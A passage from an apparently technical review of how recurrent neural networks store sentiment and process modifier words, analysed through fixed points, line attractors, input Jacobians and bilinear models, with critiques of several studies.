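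The network thus mainly counts positive and negative words. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, performs almost as well. Its accuracy on Yelp was 93.4%, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU, and on IMDB it beat all four networks. Part of the gap on Yelp comes from modifier words such as "not", the subject of the next section. Most of the other networks had the same kind of line, although the standard network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

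### How well the linear system predicts the network

At every step of many test reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the network's next state with the prediction of the linear system at the nearest slow point. The prediction was off by around 10% of the length of the state vector. This test uses real words, so it checks the expansion around zero input under the inputs the network actually receives.

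But dividing the linear system's error by the length of the state vector can make the error look small even when the system misses the effect of a word. If a word moves the state by 10% of its length, predicting no movement at all gives an error of about 10%. Dividing the error by the distance the state moves in that step would show more directly whether the linear system captures the word's effect.

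The errors accumulated over many steps and the trajectories diverged. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem lies in the approximation rather than in linear models generally. The line attractor makes errors worse because it stores them along with the evidence. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a constant error of 0.01 per word along the line grows to about 1.6 after 175 words.

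The zero-input analysis is therefore good evidence for how the network stores sentiment and for the direction in which each word pushes it, but it does not provide a linear model that can replace the network to process a whole review.

### More than two classes

Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to tasks with more classes, using the three gated architectures. They began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label for a phrase is the class whose evidence word occurs most often.

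With three classes, one might expect the network to keep three counts in three dimensions. But over 97% of the variance of its states lay in two dimensions, where the states formed an equilateral triangle. The slow points at zero input formed a triangle too, with one corner per class. The reason lies in how the network turns its output scores y₁, …, y_N into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(y_N)).

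Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so only differences between the scores matter. N scores have N − 1 independent differences. With three classes, one word of evidence for class 1 is (1, 0, 0), which becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) after subtracting the mean. The corresponding vectors for the three classes point 120 degrees apart, towards the corners of the triangle. For N classes, the vectors point towards the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in N − 1 dimensions.

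Other relations between the classes give other shapes:

| Type of task | Example | Slow points at zero input | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N exclusive classes | topics of news articles | simplex | N − 1 |
| Ordered classes | reviews with 3 or 5 possible star ratings | part of a plane | 2 |
| N independent labels | emotions in online comments | square, cube and so on | N |

For star ratings, the two dimensions correspond roughly to sentiment and intensity. The word "okay" is evidence for three stars, and one "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". When labels are independent, the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so no common part cancels. A network trained on real data with three emotion labels still had a roughly two-dimensional set of slow points. Aitken and colleagues suspect this is because few comments had several labels.

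Two of their results are evidence for these shapes and do not rely on zero input. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and found how many dimensions are needed to describe the counts. This number matched the dimension of the slow points, although the calculation involves no network. They also measured how far each word moved the state while the network was reading. Most words caused little movement within the triangle, while "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner from almost anywhere in it. The state therefore keeps its position while the network reads ordinary neutral words, which an analysis at zero input alone could not establish.

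The slow points need not be exact fixed points. In a GRU that classified news into three topics, every point in the triangle moved less than 0.1 divided by the text length at each step, which adds up to less than 0.1 over a 35-word text. Points near the corners were slower still, but Aitken and colleagues could not determine whether any was exactly fixed.

The shapes also depend on the penalty on large weights used in training. When Aitken and colleagues increased this penalty for star ratings, the plane collapsed to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. At the point, no mode decayed slowly enough to retain a word for the length of a review, yet the networks still performed better than chance. Aitken and colleagues had no explanation for this. The networks may rely on the last few words, or they may have slow modes during reading that are absent at zero input.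 Computing their eigenvalues with actual words as input would help to decide between these explanations.

### Intent detection

An intent detector identifies what a user wants from a short request, such as playing music or rating a book. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained small networks on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests with seven intents in nearly equal numbers. By the rule for exclusive classes, a six-dimensional simplex of slow points would be expected. They searched at zero input from more than 25,000 visited states and found a small number of separate points instead:

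| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddles with one repelling direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Standard | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The stable points lay farthest from the origin of the projected state space, and the saddles lay closer to it. In the 10-unit GRU, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe a saddle between each pair of attractors, but five attractors form ten pairs and only six saddles have one repelling direction, so this can hold only for some pairs. This network, like the sine-wave generator, should have an odd number of fixed points, so the total of 12 is also suspicious. The search probably missed a point or counted a slow point as fixed.

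None of these networks has an attractor for every intent, but the states at the end of the requests formed seven clusters, one per intent. Each cluster lay almost exactly in the direction of the output weights for its intent. The attractors at zero input therefore do not determine the answer by themselves. The requests that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues show have only five to seven words, so the network can give its answer before its state has settled. Counting attractors would underestimate the number of intents the network can distinguish, giving at most five instead of seven.

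It is unclear why the result differs from that of Aitken and colleagues. The intent detectors had 10 to 20 units instead of 256 and were trained without a penalty on the weights. A follow-up paper, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), again reports that the number and type of critical points vary with the architecture and the network's parameters. It also adds ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with 26 intents, one of which accounts for about 74% of the requests, and reports that the clusters for rare intents were less distinct.

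### Are words small perturbations?

An expansion around zero input assumes that each word is a modest perturbation. The size of that perturbation should be judged by its effect on the network rather than by the length of the word vector, because doubling every vector and halving the input weights leaves the network unchanged. One check is to compare the change that a word causes, F(h*, x) − F(h*, 0), with the linear estimate J_inp x. Another is to keep h* fixed and compare the recurrent Jacobians at zero, at the average word vector and at many common words.

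Holding the input at a word such as "great" would remove the fixed points in the middle of the line, as constant evidence does in the context-dependent network. The line may still work as a memory, so the second check compares Jacobians, which show whether it does. For neutral words, the slow points themselves should remain.

A reviewer of the sentiment paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked whether the natural choice for "no input" was zero, the average of all neutral words or the average of all words. They replied, in a response published by NeurIPS, that they had also linearised around the average word vector. Their final paper adds that this did not change the results, and that the average was less than 0.008 from zero. They report no separate test for neutral words. The studies of topics and intents used only zero input, and none of the three studies compares recurrent Jacobians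 at individual words.

The average is close to zero, as expected if the word vectors scatter independently around zero. The average of V such vectors is about √V times shorter than a typical one, a factor of about 181 for the 32,768-word vocabularies of Aitken and colleagues. The average can therefore be almost zero even when every word vector is far from zero. It also gives a rare word the same weight as "the", so it can differ from the average input during reading, in which common words dominate.

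A penalty on large weights can bring zero closer to the average word in its effect on the network. Suppose each word has its own input weights, as in the artificial language, and a unit needs a constant input c under the average word. Let the words supply d on average and the bias supply c − d. The part of the penalty that depends on d is then proportional to

V d² + (c − d)²,

which is smallest at d = c/(V + 1). Nearly all of the constant ends up in the bias, which remains when the input is set to zero. With the four words of the three-class language, the words supply a fifth of it. The intent detectors had no such penalty, so this argument does not apply to them.

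Even if zero and the average word agree exactly, the network may remember less while it reads. In a UGRNN, each unit follows

h(t) = g h(t−1) + (1 − g) c,

where the gate g, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state the unit keeps, and c is the new content. Take a single unit in which g and c depend only on the input, with g = σ(7 + x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The recurrent Jacobian is then simply g. Let the text consist of two words, x = −2 and x = 2, in equal numbers, so that the average word is exactly zero.

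| Input | Recurrent Jacobian | Relaxation time (steps) | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or the average word | 0.9991 | 1,097 | 85% |
| Only the word −2 | 0.9933 | 149 | 31% |
| Only the word 2 | 0.9999 | 8,104 | 98% |
| Both words equally often | varies | 292 | 55% |

The unit's memory appears to last almost four times as long at zero input as it does when the network is reading text. The Jacobians differ by less than 0.01, so the difference could easily seem negligible when whole matrices are compared. It is better to compare the relaxation times and directions of the slowest modes, and to judge those times against the length of a text.

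Exact fixed points are more sensitive than Jacobians to a small offset between zero and the average word. The slowest sentiment mode, with λ ≈ 0.999, multiplies the effect of a constant input by about 1,000, according to the slope formula for input-conditioned fixed points. An offset of 0.008 could therefore move an exact fixed point far along the line of slow points, or eliminate the fixed point, but the line itself would barely change. The conclusions about sentiment don't depend on exact fixed points, so the offset is unlikely to affect them much.

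### Zero vectors and padding in the data

In the artificial language, each word is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so no word is the zero vector. Learned word vectors are also very unlikely to be exactly zero. The most likely source of a zero vector is padding. Software usually processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones to a common length with a special token. Depending on the settings, the network skips this token, receives it as a zero vector, or receives a learned vector for it, as for a word.

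If the network reads padding at the end of a text, the input there is constant, and the frozen-input system for the padding token describes that stretch exactly. It matches the zero-input system only if the padding vector is zero. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues prepared their text with a standard Keras layer and left unlisted settings at their defaults. By default, Keras networks process padding as a word. If theirs did, the final states may have moved towards attractors of the padding system, which could have seven attractors even though the zero-input system has at most five. A fixed-point search with the input held at the padding vector would test this.

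Some evidence suggests that padding is nearly neutral in a sentiment network. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to the end of every Yelp review given to a trained GRU. Its test accuracy fell by 0.05%, or about 20 reviews. The network therefore keeps nearly all of its classifications through 50 steps of an input it can actually receive, as expected from the line attractor at zero input.

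## Modifier words that push the state off the line attractor

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each test review for a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, and accuracy fell by about 4%. The network therefore uses word order. If it only moved its state along a line attractor, each word would add a fixed amount of sentiment and the order would not matter. The slow points at zero input don't explain how the network uses word order.

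The drop is larger than the GRU's lead of 2.3 percentage points over a word-count model (95.84% against 93.57%). Shuffling separates "not" from "bad", but it also puts "not" in front of words it never modified, which causes new errors. The 2.3-point lead, about 900 of the roughly 40,000 test reviews, is therefore a better estimate of how much context improves accuracy.

### A toy language with two modifiers

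Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first built a language with known modifiers, because the modifiers in real reviews are not labeled. It has five ordinary words with valences (amounts of sentiment) of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which they compare to "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". The modifier "extremely" doubles the valence of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. Each text consists of 50 random words, except that "not" never follows another "not" within four words and "extremely" never directly follows itself. After every word, the network had to output the running total of the valences, as changed by the modifiers. For "not the the good", the total is −1.

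Like the sentiment networks, a GRU trained on this language had a line of slow points at zero input. Valence words moved the state along this line, and modifiers pushed it off. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching how long each word's effect lasts in the language.

### The input Jacobian at the displaced state

To find out what the excursion does, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how it changes the network's response to the next word:

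1. Start at a point h* on the line.
2. Apply the modifier for one step, which gives the state h_mod = F(h*, x_mod).
3. Compute the input Jacobian at h_mod, with the input at zero, and subtract the input Jacobian at h*:

ΔJ = J_inp(h_mod, 0) − J_inp(h*, 0).

The expansion point (h_mod, 0) is not a fixed point, since the state moves on from h_mod even without input. The approximation therefore covers only a single step and is linear only in the input:

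h(t) ≈ F(h_mod, 0) + J_inp(h_mod, 0) x(t).

In the toy network, the effect on the output that this formula predicts averaged about 92% of the true effect.

ΔJ has one column for every word in the vocabulary and one row for every unit, which makes it hard to interpret directly. Multiplying by the output weights w reduces each column to a single number, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo call the resulting list of numbers the modifier's barcode:

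barcode(x) = w · ΔJ x.

This number is how much the modifier changes the effect of the word x on the output. For example, in a toy network that has learned the language perfectly, "bad" changes the output by w · J_inp(h*, 0) x_bad = −1 when the state is on the line. After "not", it changes the output by w · J_inp(h_mod, 0) x_bad = +1. The barcode entry is the difference, 1 − (−1) = +2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

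| Word | Effect alone | Effect after "extremely" | Barcode of "extremely" | Effect after "not" | Barcode of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | −2 | −4 | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| bad | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| awesome | +2 | +4 | +2 | −2 | −4 |

An intensifier's barcode entry for a word has the same sign as the word's own effect, and a negator's has the opposite sign. A negator reverses the word's sentiment only if its entry is larger in magnitude than the word's own effect. For example, if "bad" has an effect of −1.0 and "not" has a barcode entry of +0.4 for "bad", the two add up to −0.6, which is weaker but still negative.

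### Modifiers in the Yelp network

For the GRU trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed ΔJ for each of the 10,000 most common words and measured its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Most words barely changed the input Jacobian, but a small number changed it a lot. They counted a word as a modifier if the norm exceeded 0.1. This threshold was arbitrary, but they report that it has little effect on the results.

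The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as expected, but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The numbers make sense in reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" have opposite meanings. The method finds words that change how the network processes later words, whether or not they are grammatical modifiers.

The barcodes covered 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words from a vocabulary of 90,000. The barcode of "the" was close to zero for all of them. "Extremely" strengthened words of both kinds, and "not" shifted positive words down and negative words up.

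To see how long the effect lasts, they gave the network a single modifier followed by padding tokens. The state left the line and returned within 5 to 10 steps. They then collected the state after each modifier, removed its component along the line, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance. In the plane of these two components, intensifiers lay on one side and negators on the other.

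The two components have similar barcodes but decay at different speeds, with mean relaxation times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. After four tokens, about 21% of an excursion along the faster component remains and about 39% along the slower one. After ten tokens, 2% and 10% remain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say in one place that a modifier's effect lasts tens of tokens and in another that it lasts a few words, and these numbers fit the shorter estimate better. The effect of "stars" depends on the faster component but hardly on the slower one. "Zero" and "five" push the state only along the faster component, which suits words that act only on the next word.

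These times apply to padding, an input that stays constant. Ordinary words can open or close the network's gates, as in the two-word UGRNN example, so an excursion may fade faster or more slowly while the network reads a real sentence. Repeating the measurement with neutral words after the modifier would show how much the times change.

They also tested whether the network depends on the excursions. At every step of every test review, they removed the component of the state in a three-dimensional modifier subspace. Accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled words. In short test reviews, the network still added up valence words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

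The random subspace is a weak control. In a network with about 200 units or more, three random directions contain less than 2% of the state's variance on average, so removing them changes little regardless of their function. Removing three other directions with as much variance as the modifier subspace would be more informative. The selective loss is better evidence, because general damage to the network would also have disturbed the counting. As with shuffling, the loss exceeds the GRU's 2.3-point lead over the word-count model. This is probably because a word-count model can compensate for the lack of modifiers during training, for example by giving "not" a negative weight, whereas the network learned its word effects with the modifiers in place.

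### What the zero-input fixed points miss

A model with two variables shows which part of this computation is visible at zero input. Let z be the position along the line and m the distance from it:

z(t) = z(t−1) + (1 + m(t−1)) v(x(t)),

m(t) = 0.5 m(t−1) + c(x(t)).

Here v is the valence of a word and c is its push off the line. Both are zero at zero input. "Bad" has v = −1 and c = 0, and "not" has v = 0 and c = −2. Suppose the network starts at a point on the line and reads "not bad". "Not" sets m to −2, and "bad" then changes z by (1 − 2) × (−1) = +1.

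At zero input, every point with m = 0 is a fixed point, so the model has a perfect line attractor. The recurrent Jacobian there has an eigenvalue of 1 for the stored sentiment and an eigenvalue of 0.5 that correctly describes how an excursion decays. But the linear approximation includes only separate terms in the displacement and the input, while the effect of "not" on "bad" comes from a product of the two, m(t−1) v(x(t)). The linear system drops this product, so it predicts that "bad" lowers z by 1 even after "not".

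The analyst can recover the product only by computing the input Jacobian at the displaced state, m = −2. There, the derivative of z with respect to the input has the factor 1 + m = −1, which reverses the effect of every valence word. A more thorough search at zero input would not recover the product, because the model has no fixed points away from the line. Using the linear system of the nearest slow point at each step, as Sussillo and Barak did for the moving average, would not help either, because m is zero at all of those points.

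The toy GRU behaves similarly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearised it at zero input, around the points on the line attractor closest to the states after "extremely" and after "not". Three modes were distinct from the rest: a slow one that stores the sentiment, a fast one that decays almost at once, and an oscillating one with a pair of complex eigenvalues. The excursion after "extremely" lay mostly along the fast mode, and the excursion after "not" lay mostly along the oscillating one. When they removed the excursion's component along the fast mode, "extremely" no longer affected a following "bad". When they removed the component along the oscillating mode, "not" no longer affected "bad" in "not the the bad".

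The zero-input fixed points therefore contain the modes that carry the excursion and show how long it lasts, but they do not show its purpose. An analyst who saw only the eigenvalues would have no reason to single out these modes from other fast ones, and might dismiss them as irrelevant to a task that needs long memory.

The usual plots also hide the excursions. In the Yelp network, the excursions lie outside the top two principal components of the visited states, because modifiers are rare and their effects brief. Suppose an excursion of size 1 is present on 10% of steps, and positions along the line have a standard deviation of 3. The excursion contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 9 for the line, or about 1% of the total. Keeping only the leading principal components would discard it as noise, even though it determines whether "bad" counts for or against a restaurant.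 Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the modifier directions only because they looked for changes in the input Jacobian.

### Holding "not" constant

Holding the input at "not" and searching for fixed points there would probably mislead the analyst, though Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report such a search. In the context-dependent decision network, holding the context signal at its value can capture the effect of context because the signal stays on while the evidence arrives, so the analysis reproduces the network's operating condition. But "not" is no longer in the input when "bad" arrives, and its effect remains only in the network's state.

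A fixed point computed with "not" as the constant input corresponds to an endless run of "not not not …", which never occurs in reviews and is excluded by the rules of the toy language. In the two-variable model, m would settle at −2/(1 − 0.5) = −4, twice as far from the line as after a single "not". The factor 1 + m would then be −3, so the analyst would conclude that "not bad" contributes +3 instead of +1.

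There might not even be a fixed point. If "not" had a slight negative valence of its own, say −0.1, z would keep rising by (−3) × (−0.1) = 0.3 at every step. In a real network, saturation or slow decay along the line would eventually stop this drift, but possibly far from any state that occurs in a review.

The same estimate can be made for the Yelp network, whose measured relaxation times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.68 and 0.79. If the response stayed linear, an endless run of "not" would move the state 1/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.1 times as far as a single "not" along the faster component and about 4.8 times as far along the slower one. A fixed-point search with "not" held constant would therefore find a state well beyond those the network visits.

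### A bilinear model and a better word count

Since the effect comes from a product of state and input, a compact description of it has to contain such products. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximate the input Jacobian after a modifier as

J_inp(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp(h*, 0) + Σ_p [(h_mod − h*) · m_p] A_p,

where the sum runs over P terms. Each m_p is a direction in the state space, and each A_p is a fixed matrix of the same size as the input Jacobian. The bracket measures how far the modifier has pushed the state along m_p, and A_p specifies how this changes the response to each word. As the state returns to the line, the bracket shrinks to zero and the modification fades with it. The model is bilinear because its effect is linear in the excursion and linear in the next word.

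They fitted the directions and matrices to the input Jacobians they had measured after the modifier words. One term captured 83% of the variation, two terms 96% and three terms 98%. An unrestricted model of this kind would need one matrix per unit, so the network uses only a small part of the contextual processing its size would allow. These percentages measure only how well the model fits these modifiers, not others.

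The bilinear model also suggests how to improve a word count. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo let 400 modifier words change the weights of the words after them, with a strength of α e^(−s/τ) at a distance of s words, where each modifier has its own α and τ. In the simpler version, a modifier rescales the ordinary weights. In the more flexible version, it switches on three additional sets of weights, matching the three terms of the bilinear model. They also added similar effects for the beginning and end of the review.

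| Model | Yelp accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With start and end effects (own weights) | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifiers and start and end effects (own weights) | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
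| Standard network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90% of the gap between the word count and the GRU, while rescaling alone closes about half. The two-variable model is too simple for the Yelp network because it can only rescale, multiplying every valence by the same factor. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo connect this to a finding in linguistics that negation is more like adding a shift to a word's sentiment than multiplying it.

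These results are good evidence that the mechanism is sufficient for the task, but less direct evidence that the GRU uses it, since a model with four times as many weights might improve for other reasons. A useful control would be to give the same effects to 400 common words that are not modifiers. The IMDB results also complicate the comparison, because the GRU hardly beats the plain word count there, leaving almost no gap to explain, and the extended model beats the GRU.

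### The beginning and end of a review

The network's initial state, before the first word, is trained along with the weights rather than set to zero. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find that it lay far from the line attractor. They explained this by its barcode, which resembled that of "extremely", with positive and negative words both strengthened. The network therefore starts each review as if it had just processed an intensifier, and the first few words count more than later ones.

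Removing the initial state's component in the two-dimensional modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while removing its component in a random plane had no effect. The contribution is small, but it shows that a fixed-point analysis can miss part of the computation for reasons other than the choice of input. No input held constant would produce this effect, because it comes from where the state starts.

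Words at the end of a review also count for more, but for a different reason. A valence word first moves the output by more than its lasting effect, and the excess decays over about 50 tokens, so words near the end still have some of it when the output is read. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced most of this excess to two modes of the recurrent Jacobian on the line, with relaxation times of about 20 and 7 tokens. The effect appears in the zero-input linear system because it involves no product of state and input.

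The excess also matters for interpreting barcodes. A barcode uses the output weights w, so it measures how a modifier changes the immediate effect of the next word, and part of that effect will decay. To find the change in what the network stores, the analyst can replace w with the selection vector ℓ of the slow mode. In the toy language the replacement makes little difference, because the network has to output the correct total after every word.

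### Later evidence

Later studies have found the line attractor again, but few have re-examined modifiers. *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023), for instance, finds line attractor dynamics in sentiment networks but explicitly leaves out phrases such as "not terrible". Aitken and colleagues had less need to study modifiers when classifying news by topic, because a word such as "football" has much the same effect anywhere in their triangle of slow points.

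Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, studied a GRU trained on IMDB reviews. Instead of finding fixed points, they fitted the one matrix that best predicts each state from the previous one, across all the words of many reviews, and examined its eigenvectors. They linked the four eigenvalues with magnitudes above 0.99 to counting positive and negative words. A different eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong". This agrees with the idea that context occupies its own directions, but they show it mainly through examples.

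Their matrix also has no input, so it averages over all the words and can't show that "not" changes the effect of "bad". They padded each review to 1,000 tokens. Fewer than 2% of reviews have 800 words or more, so at least a fifth of the steps in nearly every review were padding. The four slow eigenvalues may therefore partly describe how the network responds to padding.

The strongest independent support comes from Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*. They approximated the network as linear in the state but kept each word exact:

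F(h, x) ≈ g(x) + A(x) h,

where g(x) = F(0, x) and A(x) is the recurrent Jacobian at the state 0 and the word x. Starting from the zero state, "not bad" leads to

g(bad) + A(bad) g(not).

The first term is the effect of "bad" alone. The second depends on both words and their order, so it can capture the interaction that the zero-input linear system omits. Sun and Lu trained networks on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and used the output weights to score this term for 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. In GRUs and LSTMs, putting "not" before an adjective generally reversed the sign of its score.

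They also trained models that consist only of this formula. The version with the GRU's g and A reached 85.3% on the test phrases and 89.6% on IMDB, compared with 84.9% and 87.2% for a full GRU. Linearising in the state therefore does not reduce accuracy on these tasks, provided that each word keeps its own recurrent Jacobian. However, the expansion is accurate only for small states and, unlike the slow points, does not show where the network stores the sentiment of a long review.

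Intensifiers were harder to learn. Sun and Lu suggest this is because "very" appeared only 1,729 times in their training data and "not" 4,601 times. When they trained their formula-based models on the average over all positions in a phrase instead of only the last position, "very" strengthened adjectives as it should, and "not" weakened them.

Most current language models are transformers, which do not carry a recurrent state from word to word, so these fixed-point methods do not apply to them directly. But *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also concludes that simple addition cannot explain how such models understand negation. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction approximately separated the internal states for prompts with negation from those for prompts without it.

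### Why the standard network failed

The LSTM and the UGRNN processed modifiers much as the GRU did. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main measurements on the LSTM, with very similar results. The standard network had no clear modifier subspace. Shuffling the words did not lower its accuracy, and its output for "awful" hardly changed when "not" came before it. Its accuracy on Yelp was slightly below that of the plain word count. A sentiment network can therefore have a line attractor without any mechanism for modifiers, and a fixed-point search at zero input would not reveal whether the mechanism is present.

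In theory, a standard network could handle modifiers. Its input Jacobian is D W_in, where D contains the units' state-dependent gains. Suppose "bad" lowers the input of two units by the same amount a, and the output is the first unit minus the second. With gains of 0.9 and 0.3, "bad" changes the output by −0.9a + 0.3a = −0.6a. If "not" leaves the network in a state that swaps the two gains, the change is +0.6a. A context signal selects a stream of evidence by the same mechanism, except that here the network has to supply the signal from its own decaying state.

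Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that standard networks are hard to train, but Sun and Lu's results suggest that the form of the update matters too. With the standard network's g and A, their formula failed to reverse negative adjectives and did not converge on IMDB. In that formula, a word can only multiply each row of the recurrent weights by a factor between 0 and 1. A variant that also allows negative factors and always carries over half of the old state generally handled "not" before negative adjectives better. It also learned on IMDB, but its accuracy of 80.1% was 9.5 points below that of the version with the GRU's g and A. Sun and Lu conclude that long texts may require a more expressive A.

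## Inputs that change faster than the network settles

Sun and Lu gave every word its own recurrent Jacobian. An analyst can go further and give each symbol its own complete map, so that a sequence such as "abba" applies these maps in order. Each map has its own fixed points, but the network may switch to another map long before it reaches them. Counting each map's fixed points separately can then give the wrong number of memories.

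### One map per symbol

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them according to the symbols it reads. *Finite state machines and recurrent neural networks* (Tino, Horne and colleagues, 1998) is an early analysis of recurrent networks that imitate such machines. When the network reads symbol a, its state h changes to f_a(h) = F(h, a). If the network imitates the automaton exactly, each automaton state corresponds to a region of network states, and f_a maps each region into the region for the state the automaton enters after reading a.

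If symbol a leaves a state of the automaton unchanged, the automaton has a loop at that state, and f_a maps the matching region into itself. In their experiments, Tino and colleagues always found an attracting fixed point of f_a in such a region. When a repeated symbol takes the automaton around a cycle of m states, they found an attracting periodic orbit with m points. One of their machines has three states, A, B and C. Symbol a has loops at A and C, and the trained two-unit network had an attracting fixed point of f_a in each of those regions. Symbol b has a loop at C but swaps A and B. Under b, the network had an attracting fixed point in region C and an attracting orbit that alternated between regions A and B. A search for solutions of h = f_b(h) would miss this orbit, because f_b must be applied twice to return each of its points to itself.

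A network can imitate a loop without having an attracting fixed point for it. Tino and colleagues prove that such a point exists if the matching network states cluster around a corner of the state space, where every unit is nearly on or off, and the weights are large enough. Casey, whose related work they summarise, proved that a network that recognises the language despite small errors at every step must have an attractor for each loop. Without an attractor, a network can pass a test on short strings but fail on long ones, because the region that represented a state gradually stops representing it as the symbol repeats.

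*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) takes up the problem of counting without limit, which no finite automaton can do. Two linear maps show how a network can use fixed points to count without reaching them. If symbol a halves the state h, symbol b doubles it, and h starts at 1, then h is 2⁻ⁿ after n a's and returns to 1 after n b's. The network stores the count in the state's distance from h = 0, which is a fixed point of both maps, attracting under a and repelling under b. If the network settled at this point, it would lose the count.

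In other tasks the network has to keep track of time because the input doesn't contain it. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) divided time into "days" of ten steps. Symbol b always leads to state 2, while a leads to state 1 in the first half of the day and to state 2 in the second half. They trained standard networks with 32 units and computed the fixed point for each symbol throughout training. Every network started with one stable fixed point per symbol. As training continued, the largest eigenvalues there became a complex pair whose magnitude grew past 1. The state then circled the fixed point with a period close to ten steps for as long as the symbol was held.

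Accuracy on symbol a rose quickly at about the same time. Averaged over 15 training runs, it passed 75% when the magnitude was close to 1. When DelMastro and colleagues trained on sequences of 180 steps instead of 60, it passed 75% at a higher magnitude, which fits a clock that has to last for the whole sequence. With a magnitude of 0.97, an oscillation keeps about 16% of its size after 60 steps but only 0.4% after 180. A slightly stable fixed point can therefore still support a clock on short sequences.

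The symbols in this task are random, and a run of equal symbols lasts only two steps on average, so the network never follows one symbol's orbit for long. But the states it visited on random sequences formed two rings, one for each possible latest symbol, and position on each ring corresponded to the time of day. The rings lay around the orbits found under constant symbols. The frozen-input analysis works here despite the rapid changes because the state advances about a tenth of a turn at each step, whichever symbol arrives.

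In a second task, the effect of the symbol a depends on how long ago the previous a or b occurred. On about 80% of steps, the network receives a "null" symbol that changes nothing. The trained networks had one stable fixed point for a, one for b, and two for the null symbol, one per state of the automaton. DelMastro and colleagues propose that a and b push the network's state away from the null fixed points, and that its remaining distance from them encodes the time since the push. The null fixed points show which automaton state the network has stored, but the network encodes the time only while it is still approaching one of them.

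### Composed maps for repeated patterns

If the input repeats "ab" forever, the state generally has no reason to stop at a fixed point of f_a or of f_b, since the next symbol would move it away again. It can, however, return to the same place after each pair. Such a state solves

h = f_b(f_a(h)),

so it is a fixed point of the composed map, which applies a and then b. The analyst can find it by putting the composed map into the speed function q in place of F. Its stability depends on the product

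J_b(f_a(h)) J_a(h),

where J_a and J_b are the recurrent Jacobians under each symbol, each evaluated at the state in which that symbol arrives. For a pattern of L symbols, the product has L factors.

In more than one dimension, the eigenvalues of the factors do not determine those of the product. Take two linear maps that share the fixed point 0:

J_a = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and J_b = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5],

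with a semicolon between the rows. Both have the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, so under either symbol alone every state converges to 0. Their product J_b J_a is [0.25, 1; 1, 4.25], which has an eigenvalue of about 4.49. If the two symbols alternate, almost every state grows by this factor with each pair. This is possible because each map stretches some displacements temporarily before they shrink, and the other map takes over while they are still large.

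### A memory that neither input has

The single unit from the first section shows the opposite error, in which the frozen-input systems predict too few attractors. Its update is

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + u(t)),

and a constant input larger than 0.533 in size leaves it with one attractor. Let u alternate between +0.6 and −0.6 at every step. Held constant, +0.6 gives a single attractor at 0.989 and −0.6 gives one at −0.989. An analyst who looks only at these two systems would conclude that the unit cannot remember its earlier sign.

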